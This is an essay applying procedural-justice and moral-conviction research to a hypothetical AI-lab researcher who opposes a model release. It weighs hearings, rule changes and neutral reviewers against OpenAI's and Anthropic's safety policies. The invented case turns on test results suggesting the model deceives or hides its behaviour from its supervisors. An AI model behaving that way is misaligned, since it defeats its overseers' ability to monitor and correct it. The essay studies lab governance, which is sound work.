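Lind and Tyler proposed a different reason in 1988, the group value theory. People care about their standing in the groups they belong to, and they take fair treatment as a sign that the group respects them. If so, a hearing should make employees more willing to accept a decision even when it can't change the result, especially employees who value being part of the company. It should have less effect on someone who has already decided to leave, or who cares more about what safety researchers elsewhere think of her.

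Evidence from policing gives some reason to doubt that fair treatment works through social identity. *Procedural justice theory and the black box of causality* reports research with online participants in the United States and Britain, in which fair treatment by police made the police seem more legitimate. It did so by changing people's personal sense of power, and social identity did not explain the effect. If employees respond in the same way, a respectful hearing that leaves a researcher feeling powerless might do little to make the decision seem legitimate.

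People may also rely on fairness because they lack better information. Most employees can't directly observe whether executives deserve their trust, so they judge by whether executives listen and explain themselves, which they can see. Psychologists call this explanation fairness heuristic theory. It fits the finding that process matters more after a bad result, since, as Brockner and Wiesenfeld argue, people look harder for information when something unexpected or unpleasant happens.

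This explanation predicts that fair process will work best on staff who know least about the decision, such as new employees or people outside the safety teams. The researcher ran the tests herself, and if she also knows how the committee handled the last two models, its members' manners should have little effect on what she believes. If the explanation is right, a lab also has some reason to worry about the employees who accept its decisions, because they may be relying on a well-run meeting instead of evidence about how well the committee judges risk.

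More than one of these explanations could be right. Brockner and Wiesenfeld expected each to apply under different conditions, and a later review, *Justice, Fairness, and Employee Reactions* (Colquitt and Zipay, 2015), covers uncertainty and status as well as exchange.

### Does fairness cause acceptance?

In much of this research, the same people answer questions about both fairness and acceptance, often in the same survey. In one study that Brockner and Wiesenfeld review, bank employees who thought the bank set pay increases more fairly also tended to feel more a part of the company. But employees who already felt part of the bank might well have judged its pay procedures more favorably for that reason.

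Trinkner and colleagues (2019), in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*, discuss the same problem in policing. People who already think the police are legitimate may see police behaviour as fairer, and people who already obey the law may tend to see the police as both fair and legitimate. In either case, a survey would find the correlation the theory predicts even if fair treatment changed nobody's mind.

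*Institutional Legitimacy and Procedural Justice* recounts a similar dispute about the US Supreme Court. In 1989 Gibson argued that perceptions of procedural fairness did not influence compliance with the Court's unpopular rulings. Tyler and Rasinski replied in 1991 that these perceptions had an indirect influence, because they correlated with the Court's perceived legitimacy. Gibson questioned whether perceived fairness caused perceived legitimacy or the reverse, and neither side had conclusive evidence. This is unfortunate, because unpopular rulings are a better comparison for a contested release than most workplace decisions are.

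In 2017 the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep made the broadest version of this criticism. They accepted that people who think the police treat them fairly tend to see the police as legitimate, and that those who see the police as legitimate tend to obey the law, with a few exceptions. But they argued that nobody had established that changing how police treat people would change people's beliefs or behaviour.

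In *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep (2020) mainly object that history, culture, family and neighbourhood shape people's views of the police over a lifetime, so one or two polite encounters may do little to change them. They reject some readers' interpretation of their argument as a complaint about a lack of randomised trials. They think fair treatment has value whether or not it reduces crime.

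In his 2017 reply, Tyler largely conceded that policing had few experiments, but he argued that experiments and other causal studies in different settings were good enough for police reform to go ahead. He has a good case on the narrower question of whether procedure affects people's reactions. In the mock trials and in Greenberg's laboratory, the researchers varied the procedure themselves, so the students' existing attitudes can't easily explain the results. But those experiments measured reactions soon after a single event. Nagin and Telep's objection is about longer-lasting beliefs, and it seems at least as strong for an AI lab. An employee's opinion of the safety review probably depends on everything she has seen management do since she joined, and her forty minutes are a small part of that.

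*Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) later reported a large field trial of the kind that had been missing. The researchers randomly assigned 120 high-crime streets in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and 28 officers to two groups. Officers in one group had 40 hours of training in voice, neutrality, respect and trustworthy motives, while the others had half a day on standard tactics. Observers who didn't know which officers had taken the longer course then rode along on 129 shifts.

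The training led officers to treat people more fairly and make many fewer arrests. Crime incidents on their streets fell by 14% relative to the other streets. Residents of the trained officers' streets were less likely to think that police harassed people or used unnecessary force, but they were not significantly more likely to see the police as fair or legitimate.

Crime fell without a detectable change in people's belief in the authority's right to be obeyed, which is awkward for the standard theory that fair treatment reduces crime by creating that belief. The belief may have changed too little for the trial to detect. On the streets assigned to trained officers, officers from the study accounted for only about half to three-fifths of police time, and many residents may never have met one. About a third of the sampled households answered the surveys, and only 17% did in Houston after the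 pandemic forced interviewers to use the telephone.

*Evaluating the causal mechanisms from procedural justice* found roughly the opposite in a survey experiment, in which 2,003 American adults read about a traffic stop where the officer's behaviour varied. Better treatment was associated with higher perceived legitimacy but not significantly with compliance. Follow-up tests also found signs of confounding, so something other than the officer's fairness may explain the result for legitimacy. Better hearings at a lab might likewise reduce resignations or strengthen staff's belief in its right to decide, without doing both.

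### From pay cuts to dangerous models

Most of the people in these studies had something personal at stake, such as a verdict, a job or a week's wages. Greenberg's factory workers could make up some of their losses by taking tools home. The researcher has little to recover for herself, because the people she worries about are mostly outside the company. If fair treatment works by reducing resentment over a personal loss, it may have little effect on her. She might like the committee, agree that its members heard her out, and still think a regulator should see her test results. Her objection may also be a moral conviction, which psychologists have studied separately.

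Her expertise may also make a fair procedure less effective at reducing her resentment. The psychologist Robert Folger suggested that people resent a bad result most when they can easily imagine a better one, and that a fair procedure makes the better one harder to imagine. The researcher already recommended a specific alternative in her memo.

Experts respond to good explanations, at least when the decision is about their own work. Brockner and Wiesenfeld cite a study of 106 scholars who had submitted papers to the *Journal of Applied Psychology*. The quality of the editor's explanation mattered more to whether they thought the result was fair when the journal had rejected their paper than when it had invited a revision. This suggests it would help for the committee to explain exactly why the researcher's results fell short. But unlike a scholar, who can send a rejected paper to another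 journal, a safety researcher who is unconvinced has no other committee to try, and the model will probably be public before she could find one.

Thibaut and Walker thought that different disputes called for different procedures. According to *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, their later work separated "cognitive conflicts", which are about what is true, from conflicts of interest, which are about who should get what. They preferred an inquisitorial procedure for disputes about the truth, even though they had found in experiments that people think adversarial hearings are fairer.

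A disputed release involves both kinds of conflict. Whether the model hides its behaviour from its supervisors is a question of fact, so Thibaut and Walker would give a neutral investigator more control over the evidence than either the researcher or the product team. How much risk the company may impose on the public in return for the benefits of a release is a conflict of interest, so they would let each side argue its own case. The public is one of those sides, but it has no representative in the discussion unless the researcher counts as one.

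## Which matters most: a hearing, consistent rules or a neutral judge?

The factory president in Greenberg's study gave his workers reasons, expressed regret and answered questions for an hour, so nobody can tell which of these reduced the theft. Knowing would help a lab that wants dissenting staff to accept its safety decisions. The lab could give the researcher in the invented case a longer hearing, keep to its published thresholds, or let people who gain nothing from the launch decide. A hearing takes an afternoon, while a fixed threshold or a decision-maker with no stake could delay a very profitable product.

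### Speaking without influence

The best-known evidence that people value a hearing for its own sake is a 1990 experiment by the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley. Some students gave their opinion before an experimenter set them a work target, some gave it only afterwards, when it could make no difference, and some never gave it. The students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure was fairest, but even those who spoke too late thought it fairer than those who had no say did.

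The effect appears in behavior as well as in questionnaires. In a laboratory game played for money, subordinates who could tell the person dividing a sum what they thought later gave that person about 90% more, on average, than subordinates who couldn't.

Some of the benefit of speaking in the 1990 experiment still seems to come from the hope of influence, since speaking before the decision worked better than speaking after it. That share may be larger than the comparison suggests, because people who speak after a decision often think they might still affect the result, as Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014) point out in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*.

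To test this hope directly, they asked 129 students to list uses for a cardboard box and told them that the more creative half would each win $5. Some students then spent four minutes explaining why their ideas were more creative than other people's, while the rest wrote about their home towns. The students who had argued their case were clearly more confident of winning, even though half the contestants would lose regardless of what they wrote. They had apparently overlooked that their rivals were arguing too. Across two experiments, these higher hopes explained only part of why having a say made the procedure seem fair. Still, if a committee hears both the researcher and the product team, both may well leave expecting to win.

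How the loser then feels depends partly on what her colleagues think. In experiments that Folger and others published in 1979, people who had a say over an unfair payment and then learned that a peer also thought it unfair were less satisfied than people who had no say. Psychologists call this the frustration effect. It should worry a lab, because safety researchers often talk to each other, and the researcher's teammates have probably read her memo.

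Giving people a voice can also fail when they suspect that the decision-maker never meant to consider their views, a practice management researchers call "pseudo voice". In a survey of 137 employees of a Dutch healthcare organisation, those who reported more chance to influence decisions also reported speaking up more often, but this relationship was weaker among those who thought their managers disregarded what they said. Employees who spoke up less also reported more conflict in their teams.

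The researchers concluded that insincere invitations to speak backfire, but their results suggest that a hearing does little good if the manager ignores what staff say, not that it does more harm than no hearing. When disregard was above about 2.5 on a scale where 7 was the most, the researchers could no longer detect a statistical link from the opportunity to speak, through speaking up, to less conflict. The survey was also done only once, in one organisation, so conflict within teams may have led people to speak less and think worse of their managers.

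The 14 managers who answered the same questions admitted to ignoring suggestions slightly more than the employees had noticed. An insincere hearing can therefore go undetected, at least for a while. The researchers expected such a hearing to work for a single decision but to fail once employees had seen their suggestions ignored several times. Staff at a lab that releases a model every few months have many chances to notice.

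Voice without influence seems to help as long as people believe that somebody weighed what they said. *Feeling heard*, a 2023 paper, treats the feeling that decision-makers take your views into account as part of having a voice, even if those views don't change the decision. The students in the 1990 experiment could easily believe that their views were considered, because they had no history with the experimenter and little at stake. The researcher knows what happened to the last three memos, has colleagues who agree with her, and thinks the result could be disastrous, so her situation is closer to the ones in which voice fails.

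OpenAI's published procedure doesn't give her a hearing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives staff a better chance to contribute. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the overall dangers from its models and whether the benefits justify them. Before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report, the company must seek "comprehensive internal feedback" on its weaknesses. Both officers receive that feedback with the report and then pass it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A critical memo could therefore reach people with no financial stake, though only after the decision. The reports also follow a schedule rather than accompanying each new model. Anthropic promises a separate risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the policy doesn't require the same feedback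 process for it.

Neither company's policy promises the researcher a reply on the substance of her memo, although a short written answer would cost very little.

### When the company rewrites the rules

In management research, a psychological contract is the set of promises that employees believe their employer has made. Sandra Robinson and Denise Rousseau (1994) surveyed 128 management graduates two years into their jobs and found that about 55% thought their employer had broken such a promise. Those graduates trusted their employers less and were more likely to have left. Robinson later followed 125 newly hired managers for two and a half years. Managers who trusted the company at the start were less likely to conclude that it had broken its promises, and they lost less trust when they did. Employees may therefore see the same change to a lab's safety rules as a correction or a betrayal,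 depending on how much they already trusted management.

Expectations can even cancel the benefit of a hearing. In a 1996 experiment by Kees van den Bos and colleagues, a chance to speak did not make the procedure seem fairer to students who had first learned that they wouldn't get one.

For some lab staff, a published safety commitment is part of their psychological contract with the company. Someone who took the job because the company had said when it would stop has more reason than most to notice if it changes that commitment.

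OpenAI's 2023 promise to its alignment researchers shows how much can depend on wording. That July, the company said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than humans, over four years. The 20% was a share of a fixed amount that excluded later purchases, and the promise set no yearly schedule. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the company had never provided that much and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. They also said that nobody had made clear how to calculate the 20%. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, saying it was integrating the work more deeply into the rest of its research. As far as the public record shows, the promise lapsed without anyone revising it, so staff had no new wording to dispute.

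OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework more openly. Under the first version, from December 2023, it could release only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower with safeguards in place. Under the April 2025 version, release depends on whether a model's safeguards are good enough for its capabilities. That version also adds the clause on rivals with weaker safeguards. OpenAI justified the clause by saying that a rival's dangerous release would raise the risk to the world anyway and limit how much OpenAI could lower it. The company published the exception in advance and attached conditions, which is much better than letting a promise lapse.

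Anthropic's revision is the hardest case, because its old text was the firmest. The original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind, in the wording that PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still promised that if a model needed safeguards the company didn't have ready, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until it did. (A footnote did let the company lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, so a careful reader had some warning.)

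The version that took effect in February 2026 splits the company's safety measures into two groups. The company plans to carry out the first group whatever anyone else does. It recommends the second for the whole industry, but now says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It keeps part of the old pause for a narrower case. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it will soon have a "highly capable" model and that no competitor will, it will delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. A model counts as highly capable if, for example, it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In April the company clarified that it also remains free to pause at any other time. That freedom has some value, but the researcher can't file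 a complaint if the company chooses not to use it.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for rewriting its policy. It had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was inconclusive, and stronger models were available before such studies finished. Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. One company alone might also find the highest safeguards impossible. RAND, a research organisation, had described the top level of security as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

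Its main argument was that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member described the old approach as tying the company to the mast. The comparison is a good one, but it also helps the critics, because Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast knowing that he would later want to steer towards the Sirens and would have convincing reasons at the time.

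In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a blog post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy the most significant update to the policy so far. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now think no lab's safety commitments are worth anything.

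Of Anthropic's reasons for withdrawing its promise to pause, the ambiguous tests are more convincing than competition. Anthropic discovered the ambiguity by using its policy, and a threshold that nobody can apply gives staff little consistency. People applying such a threshold are also tempted to conclude that no model has quite crossed it, if crossing it would mean stopping. But Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, and a promise to pause constrains a company only when pausing is against its interests. An employee could reasonably say that Anthropic withdrew the promise just as it was about to constrain the company.

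The timing of the policy change can be used to defend it or to criticize it. Anthropic says that it changed the policy before reaching the higher safety levels, so it wasn't bending a rule to release a particular model. But on 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule this out with confidence. In May 2025, the same month it first applied a particular security standard to its models, the company had narrowed that standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

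It also matters whether revisions ever make a launch harder. If they all make it easier, staff will find it hard to believe that the company is just learning. Anthropic's record is mixed. In 2024 it admitted that it had finished some tests three days later than its policy allowed, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, partly because, it said, hurried tests are worse. That reason is plausible, but it is also convenient for the company. But in April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers, which can only make management's position harder.

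The procedure for changing the rules gives staff less protection than the rules do. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it in consultation with the trust, whose consent it doesn't need. Anthropic promises to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so people may get no notice. Anthropic could make revisions easier to accept by circulating drafts, answering objections, and keeping the old rules for any model already under review. The researcher would then know that nobody had moved a threshold because of her results.

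### People with a stake in the launch

People do hold a decision-maker's interests against it, but they may trust it more if it admits them. Bart Terwel and colleagues (2009) ran experiments about carbon capture and storage, a technology for burying emissions underground. Participants trusted industrial companies less than environmental groups because they assumed the companies were serving themselves. They also trusted a company less when it gave environmental reasons for its plans than when it gave economic ones, which seemed more honest. If lab staff react similarly, an executive who admits that a launch is partly about revenue may lose less trust than one who talks only about the mission. Sceptical staff would also find Anthropic's argument about competition hard to believe, even if it is right, because it gives a public-spirited reason for doing something profitable.

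Admitting a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers helped people estimate the value of coins in a jar, and earned more if the estimates were too high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

The sums at the leading labs are very large. In *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at $100 billion by July 2026. Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was preparing for a share offering that could value it at up to $1 trillion, and the *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that Anthropic had hired lawyers to prepare for its own.

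Staff have a financial stake too. Current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of their shares in a single sale in October 2025. A lab therefore can't get a neutral committee just by replacing executives with ordinary employees. The researcher probably owns shares herself, so she is arguing against her own financial interest, which is a reason to take her more seriously than a colleague who wants the launch.

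None of this proves that executives make bad safety decisions, since a disaster caused by a model could ruin shareholders too. But shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, while the harm could far exceed the company's value, so they have too little financial incentive to prevent it. A delay also costs them money straight away.

Both companies give some role to people who have less to gain. OpenAI's board committee can review a launch decision, but doesn't have to approve it beforehand. Anthropic goes further when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the extra risk from its own relatively small. The board and the trust must then both explicitly approve the Risk Report. The trust's members, who have no financial stake, can therefore block a decision that relies on the argument a commercially minded executive would find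 most tempting. However, the policy doesn't specify who judges whether the argument played a "major role", and in other cases the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

Organisations that review Anthropic's Risk Reports can't have a financial interest in the company. The individual reviewers can't have one either, and they can't be related to, live with or be in a relationship with anyone who works there. But Anthropic has to commission a full review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out too much for an outside researcher to assess it meaningfully. Otherwise, a full review is required only if Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. In February 2026 Anthropic said that its models did not yet require external review, though it was running pilots.

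When a review does happen, the reviewers receive the report within a week of the board getting it and have 30 days to comment. The chief executive has normally approved it by then, so the reviewers are in much the same position as the students who gave their opinion after the experimenter had set the target. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing these reviews before the board and the trust consider a report.

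In October 2026 the company let outsiders in at an earlier stage, giving six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access like an employee's. It likened them to resident bank examiners in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations that study AI models: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In December the White House said that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Hiring the auditors would implement a voluntary accord that the companies had signed with President Trump in September.

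| Outsider | What they can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Read a nearly complete report and publish their disagreements | Stop a release, or normally comment before the chief executive decides |
| Anthropic's yearly compliance reviewer | Check whether the company followed its policy's main procedures | Judge whether its decisions were right |
| METR at Anthropic | Work inside the company and publish reports that it can't veto | Stop a release, or publish details covered by Anthropic's narrow redactions |
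| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Work inside the company within an agreed scope and publish independently | Stop a release, or publish what OpenAI redacts as confidential; OpenAI can also request delays |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Examine the companies from outside | Rely on legal force, because the accord is voluntary |

Like bank examiners, METR works inside the company. But bank examiners answer to a regulator that can order a bank to change what it does, whereas METR can publish a critical report and hope that the board, the public or a government acts on it.

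An embedded evaluator could still help the researcher by looking at her test results and giving an opinion that doesn't depend on the launch date. If METR agreed with the committee, she would have a better reason to doubt her conclusion than any the committee could give her, and the company would find the memo harder to ignore if METR agreed with her. But evaluators can settle only the factual part of the dispute, not how much risk the company may impose on the public.

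Auditors can also lose their neutrality, depending on who chooses and pays them. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59%. The researchers then randomly chose a group of plants, assigned their auditors, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution.

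Under the White House accord, the companies hire their own auditors, as the factories did, and must do so a month before the government's deadline for setting minimum standards for internal controls. Embedded evaluators, even those that take no fee, depend on the lab for access and may worry about losing it after a harsh report. Anthropic's promise not to veto METR's reports protects reports already written, but METR would also need to know that it could come back afterwards.

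### Comparing the three

A hearing has the best experimental support, but partly because it is easy to test. A psychologist can give some students a hearing and deny it to others in a single afternoon, but can't vary a company's ten-year record of keeping its word. Tyler's Chicago interviews compared more elements at once. Seven elements each contributed to whether people thought the police or courts had treated them fairly, including the chance to present their side and the absence of bias, but not consistency. However, someone who meets a judge once can hardly tell whether the judge treats everyone alike, while an employee who has watched several releases has a much better idea of whether the lab applies its rules consistently.

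For staff who oppose a launch, neutrality probably matters most, although this is inferred from studies of other settings. A hearing helps people who believe the decision-maker took them seriously, and a broken promise does less damage among people who already trusted management. Staff will find it harder to trust a committee, or to believe it took them seriously, if its members will profit from the launch. A committee with nothing to gain could reject the researcher's memo or change a threshold and arouse less suspicion. It would still have to understand her results, and outsiders may know the model less well than the people who built it.

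A hearing is the easiest of the three to provide, so a lab has little excuse for not offering one. Labs have been much slower to give up control to people without a stake. Outsiders can now see and publish more than they could a year ago. But among the bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic, only Anthropic's trust both has no financial stake and can veto a decision to go ahead, and it can do so in only one kind of case.

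## Does fair process work on people with strong moral convictions?

A committee with no stake in the launch would give staff one less reason to distrust its decision, but some employees might object to the release whoever approved it. The psychologist Linda Skitka argues that people who hold a view as a moral conviction judge a decision mainly by whether they think the outcome is right, and much less by how it was reached. If that is true of lab staff, fair process may work worst on the dissenters who feel most obliged to act.

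### What makes a conviction moral

*The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) defines a moral conviction as the belief that an attitude reflects one's core feelings or beliefs about fundamental issues of right and wrong. It distinguishes moral convictions from preferences, which are matters of taste, and from conventions, which hold only where a group or an authority has set the rule. For example, Americans think it is wrong to drive on the left in the United States but don't mind the British doing it in Britain.

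Researchers measure moral conviction by asking people, typically on a scale from 1 to 5, how much their feelings about an issue connect to their "core moral beliefs or convictions". They don't decide in advance which issues are moral. Three employees could oppose the same launch, one because she dislikes the product, another because the company has always waited for a second round of tests, and the third because he thinks it is wrong to expose the public to its risks. Only the third has a moral conviction about the launch, though the other two may feel just as strongly.

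An attitude can therefore be extreme, important and certain without being moral. An engineer may be sure that a benchmark is badly designed, and think it matters a great deal, without thinking that anyone has done wrong. People also behave differently when their attitudes are moral. Novak and Skitka (2025), in *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction*, describe an experiment in which students gave their views on torturing suspected terrorists and, at least a day later, joined an online discussion where everyone else seemed to disagree with them. Students with stronger moral convictions resisted the majority more, even after the researchers controlled for other measures of attitude strength.

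People also tend to experience their moral convictions as facts. Skitka and colleagues report a correlation of 0.50 across 21 issues between the strength of a moral conviction and the belief that it is objectively true. An employee with a moral objection to a release may therefore feel that she is pointing out a fact the committee has missed.

### A murder trial, a custody battle and the Supreme Court

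In *When Due Process Is of No Consequence*, Skitka and Houston (2001) gave each of 136 students one of twelve versions of a newspaper story about a man on trial for murdering a young couple. In some versions he had bragged to friends about the killings, in others a friend of his had bragged about them, and in the rest people who knew the case disagreed about his guilt. The detective either lied or told the truth to get a search warrant, and the jury either convicted or acquitted the man.

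Whether the verdict matched the man's guilt explained 41% of the variation in how fair students thought the outcome was, while the fairness of the procedure explained 3%. The procedure seemed to affect their view of the outcome only when they didn't know whether he was guilty, and even then the result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

In a second experiment, with 123 students, the man was either executed after a proper trial or shot dead by a victim's father on his way into the courthouse. Students who knew that he was guilty, or that he was innocent, thought the execution was about as fair as the shooting. Those who didn't know thought the execution was fairer. But each of the six groups had only about 20 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the trial on those who knew.

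The paper's title overstates the first experiment's results. Students who read about the lying detective rated the procedure as less fair, and his conduct explained slightly more of those ratings (17%) than the match between guilt and verdict did (14%). But his dishonesty didn't much change their opinion of the verdict. Similarly, an employee could sincerely say in a survey that the committee ran a good process and still reject its decision.

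The experiments also produced moral convictions in an unusual way. Skitka and Houston told students whether the man was guilty, and relied on them to believe already that courts should punish the guilty and free the innocent. Certainty alone might explain the results, since someone who already knows the answer has little need for a procedure to find it. Skitka and Houston accepted that their findings also fit fairness heuristic theory, according to which people judge by the process when they lack better information. They also said they still needed to show more clearly that these convictions, which they called "moral mandates", differ from other strong attitudes.

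In a study published in 2002, Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen examined a real case on which people had their own convictions. Elián González was five when his mother drowned bringing him from Cuba by boat. His father in Cuba and his relatives in Miami fought over him until federal officers took him from the relatives' home in a predawn raid. Several weeks later he went back to Cuba with his father. Skitka and Mullen surveyed a national random sample several weeks before the raid, just after it, and on the day he left. As Skitka and Houston summarise the results, the strength of people's moral convictions about the case best predicted whether they accepted the outcome and thought it fair. Adding their earlier opinions of how fairly the government was handling the case didn't significantly improve the predictions.

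However, people formed those opinions before the raid, which was part of the procedure. Someone who thought the government had negotiated fairly could reasonably change her mind about the procedure's fairness after officers took a child by force before dawn.

In 2009 Skitka, Bauman and Lytle published a study of reactions to *Gonzales v. Oregon*, the 2006 US Supreme Court ruling that left states free to allow physician-assisted suicide. Before the ruling, they had asked people how legitimate and fair they thought the Court was. They reported that these answers predicted acceptance of the ruling less well than the strength of people's moral convictions about assisted suicide did. People with strong convictions thought the ruling was fair and binding if they supported assisted suicide, and unfair and not binding if they opposed it, however legitimate they had found the Court at the start. A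 later study found the same pattern after the Court struck down laws against same-sex marriage.

This is a closer parallel to a lab than a fictional murder trial is, because the Court is a standing authority that people have an opinion of before it rules. But the public had no hearing in these cases. Skitka and colleagues also describe another experiment from 2009, which gave some participants a say in a group's decision about a charity donation. The chosen charity's aims either matched or opposed the participants' views on abortion. Participants thought it was fairer to have a say than not, but having one did not affect whether they thought the choice of charity was fair. For those with strong moral convictions about abortion, only the charity's aims mattered to that judgment.

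The effect appears in behavior as well as in questionnaire answers. In a 2008 study by Mullen and Nadler, people read about a legal decision and then filled in a form with a pen that the experimenters had asked them to return. They were more likely to steal the pen if the decision went against their moral convictions than if it agreed with them.

### Tyler's side of the argument

The psychologists Jaime Napier and Tom Tyler reanalysed this evidence in 2008 and found that fair process still mattered to people with moral convictions. Skitka and Mullen replied in the same journal issue with *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns About Procedural Fairness* (2008). They argued that such people accept a decision mainly if it is the morally "correct" one, and that their prior opinion of the procedure has "surprisingly little or no effect". They conceded that this prior opinion sometimes predicts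 what people think of the procedure afterwards, even when they have a moral stake in the outcome.

Part of the disagreement is over what "override" means. Napier and Tyler needed only to find some effect of fair process among people with moral convictions to show that it still matters. Skitka and Mullen would need evidence that the effect is close to zero to show that it doesn't. Failing to detect an effect doesn't establish this, and neither does finding that conviction predicts acceptance better than fairness does, since the weaker predictor may still have a real effect.

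The timing of the questions also matters. If a survey asks about fairness after a decision, people who hate the result may rate the process lower because of it. Skitka and Mullen use opinions collected before the decision, which seems to separate cause from effect more cleanly. But those opinions can't reflect what happens later, such as a raid or, in a lab, whether the committee answered the memo. Their statistics are good evidence that a reputation for fairness does little to make people accept a result they think is immoral, but weaker evidence that a good hearing does little.

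Later work mostly supports Skitka, though with some of the same gaps. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy*, told 528 people about a man whom the police punished with a $1,000 fine and 100 hours of community service for a disruptive protest. Participants rated the police's legitimacy at 3.15 out of 7 when he was protesting against government corruption, and at 4.50 when he was demanding the right to treat animals however he liked. They also said they would be less willing to obey the police who had punished the anti-corruption protester. In another of the five experiments, Alam and Rai also varied the police department's reputation for fair procedures, and only agreement with the protester predicted willingness to obey.

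These participants were imagining what they would do, and the moral difference between the two protests may have been larger than the difference in reputation. Still, the loss of authority extended to an unrelated new rule about a park's closing time. If lab staff react similarly, an employee who thinks one release was immoral may also take the company's other rules less seriously, including those on confidentiality.

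Novak and Skitka, summarising the research in 2025, say that being heard and treated respectfully has "weak or no effects" on whether people with strong moral convictions accept a decision. A weak effect would be partly consistent with Napier and Tyler's view, so the two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest.

### When a bad result makes the process look unfair

People who reject an outcome on moral grounds may also think the process was unfair. In the murder-trial experiment, students rated the fairness of the procedure on a scale from -4 to 4. They rated it 1.66 when the jury acquitted an innocent man and -2.21 when it convicted him. When they didn't know whether he was guilty, the verdict made no difference to their ratings.

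Mullen and Skitka (2006) found this reverse inference in newspaper editorials about the trial of the police officers who beat Rodney King. The editorials discussed the trial's procedures only after the jury acquitted the officers, although there were possible reasons for concern beforehand. In two other studies, Mullen and Skitka tested three explanations: that people look harder for flaws after a bad result, that they favour the side that shares their views, and that anger at the result affects their opinion of everything else. The evidence supported the anger explanation.

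General distrust of authority is a less likely explanation. Skitka (2002) found that people with moral convictions about abortion, civil rights or immigration considered political institutions about as fair as other people did, as long as those institutions posed no obvious threat to their convictions.

People can also infer whether a procedure was fair from its result when they have no moral conviction at stake. In *I win it's fair, you win it's not*, Kandul and Nikolaychuk (2023) ran a game in which a procedure chose who would divide a sum of money. The procedure seemed to depend on what the players did but was in effect random. Players tended to see it as more legitimate when the result favored them. At a lab, the result of a safety review may therefore shape the product team's belief that the review was fair as much as it shapes the researcher's belief that it wasn't.

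A manager could misuse this research to dismiss complaints. If the researcher says after losing that the committee never opened her test results, her anger may explain why she complained, but it has no bearing on whether the complaint is true. It can also be reasonable to judge a procedure by its outcome. If a jury convicts a man you know to be innocent, you have some evidence that its procedure is bad. The Rodney King editorials may likewise have been right about the trial, even though they criticized it only after the verdict.

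A lab could reduce the problem by asking staff to comment on the procedure before they know the result. They could say whether they object to the committee's members, the threshold or the time allowed for tests. Their comments might still reflect the result they expect, but nobody could attribute them to disappointment at the decision.

### Moral and factual objections to a release

The researcher in the invented case could object to the release for either of two reasons. She might think the committee has underestimated how often the model deceives its supervisors, or how much harm could follow. Or she might accept its estimate but think it is wrong to impose that risk on people who never agreed to it. One way to find out is to ask whether she would drop her objection if an outside evaluator repeated her tests and found that the deception was far rarer than she thought. If she would, her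 objection is mainly factual.

The table shows what the two theories seem to predict. It separates people who are sure of the facts from people who aren't, because certainty mattered so much in the murder-trial experiment.

| Her view | Tyler's procedural fairness theory | Skitka's moral conviction theory |
|---|---|---|
| The risk estimate might be wrong | A fair process makes her more willing to accept the release | The same, because she has no clear idea of the right result |
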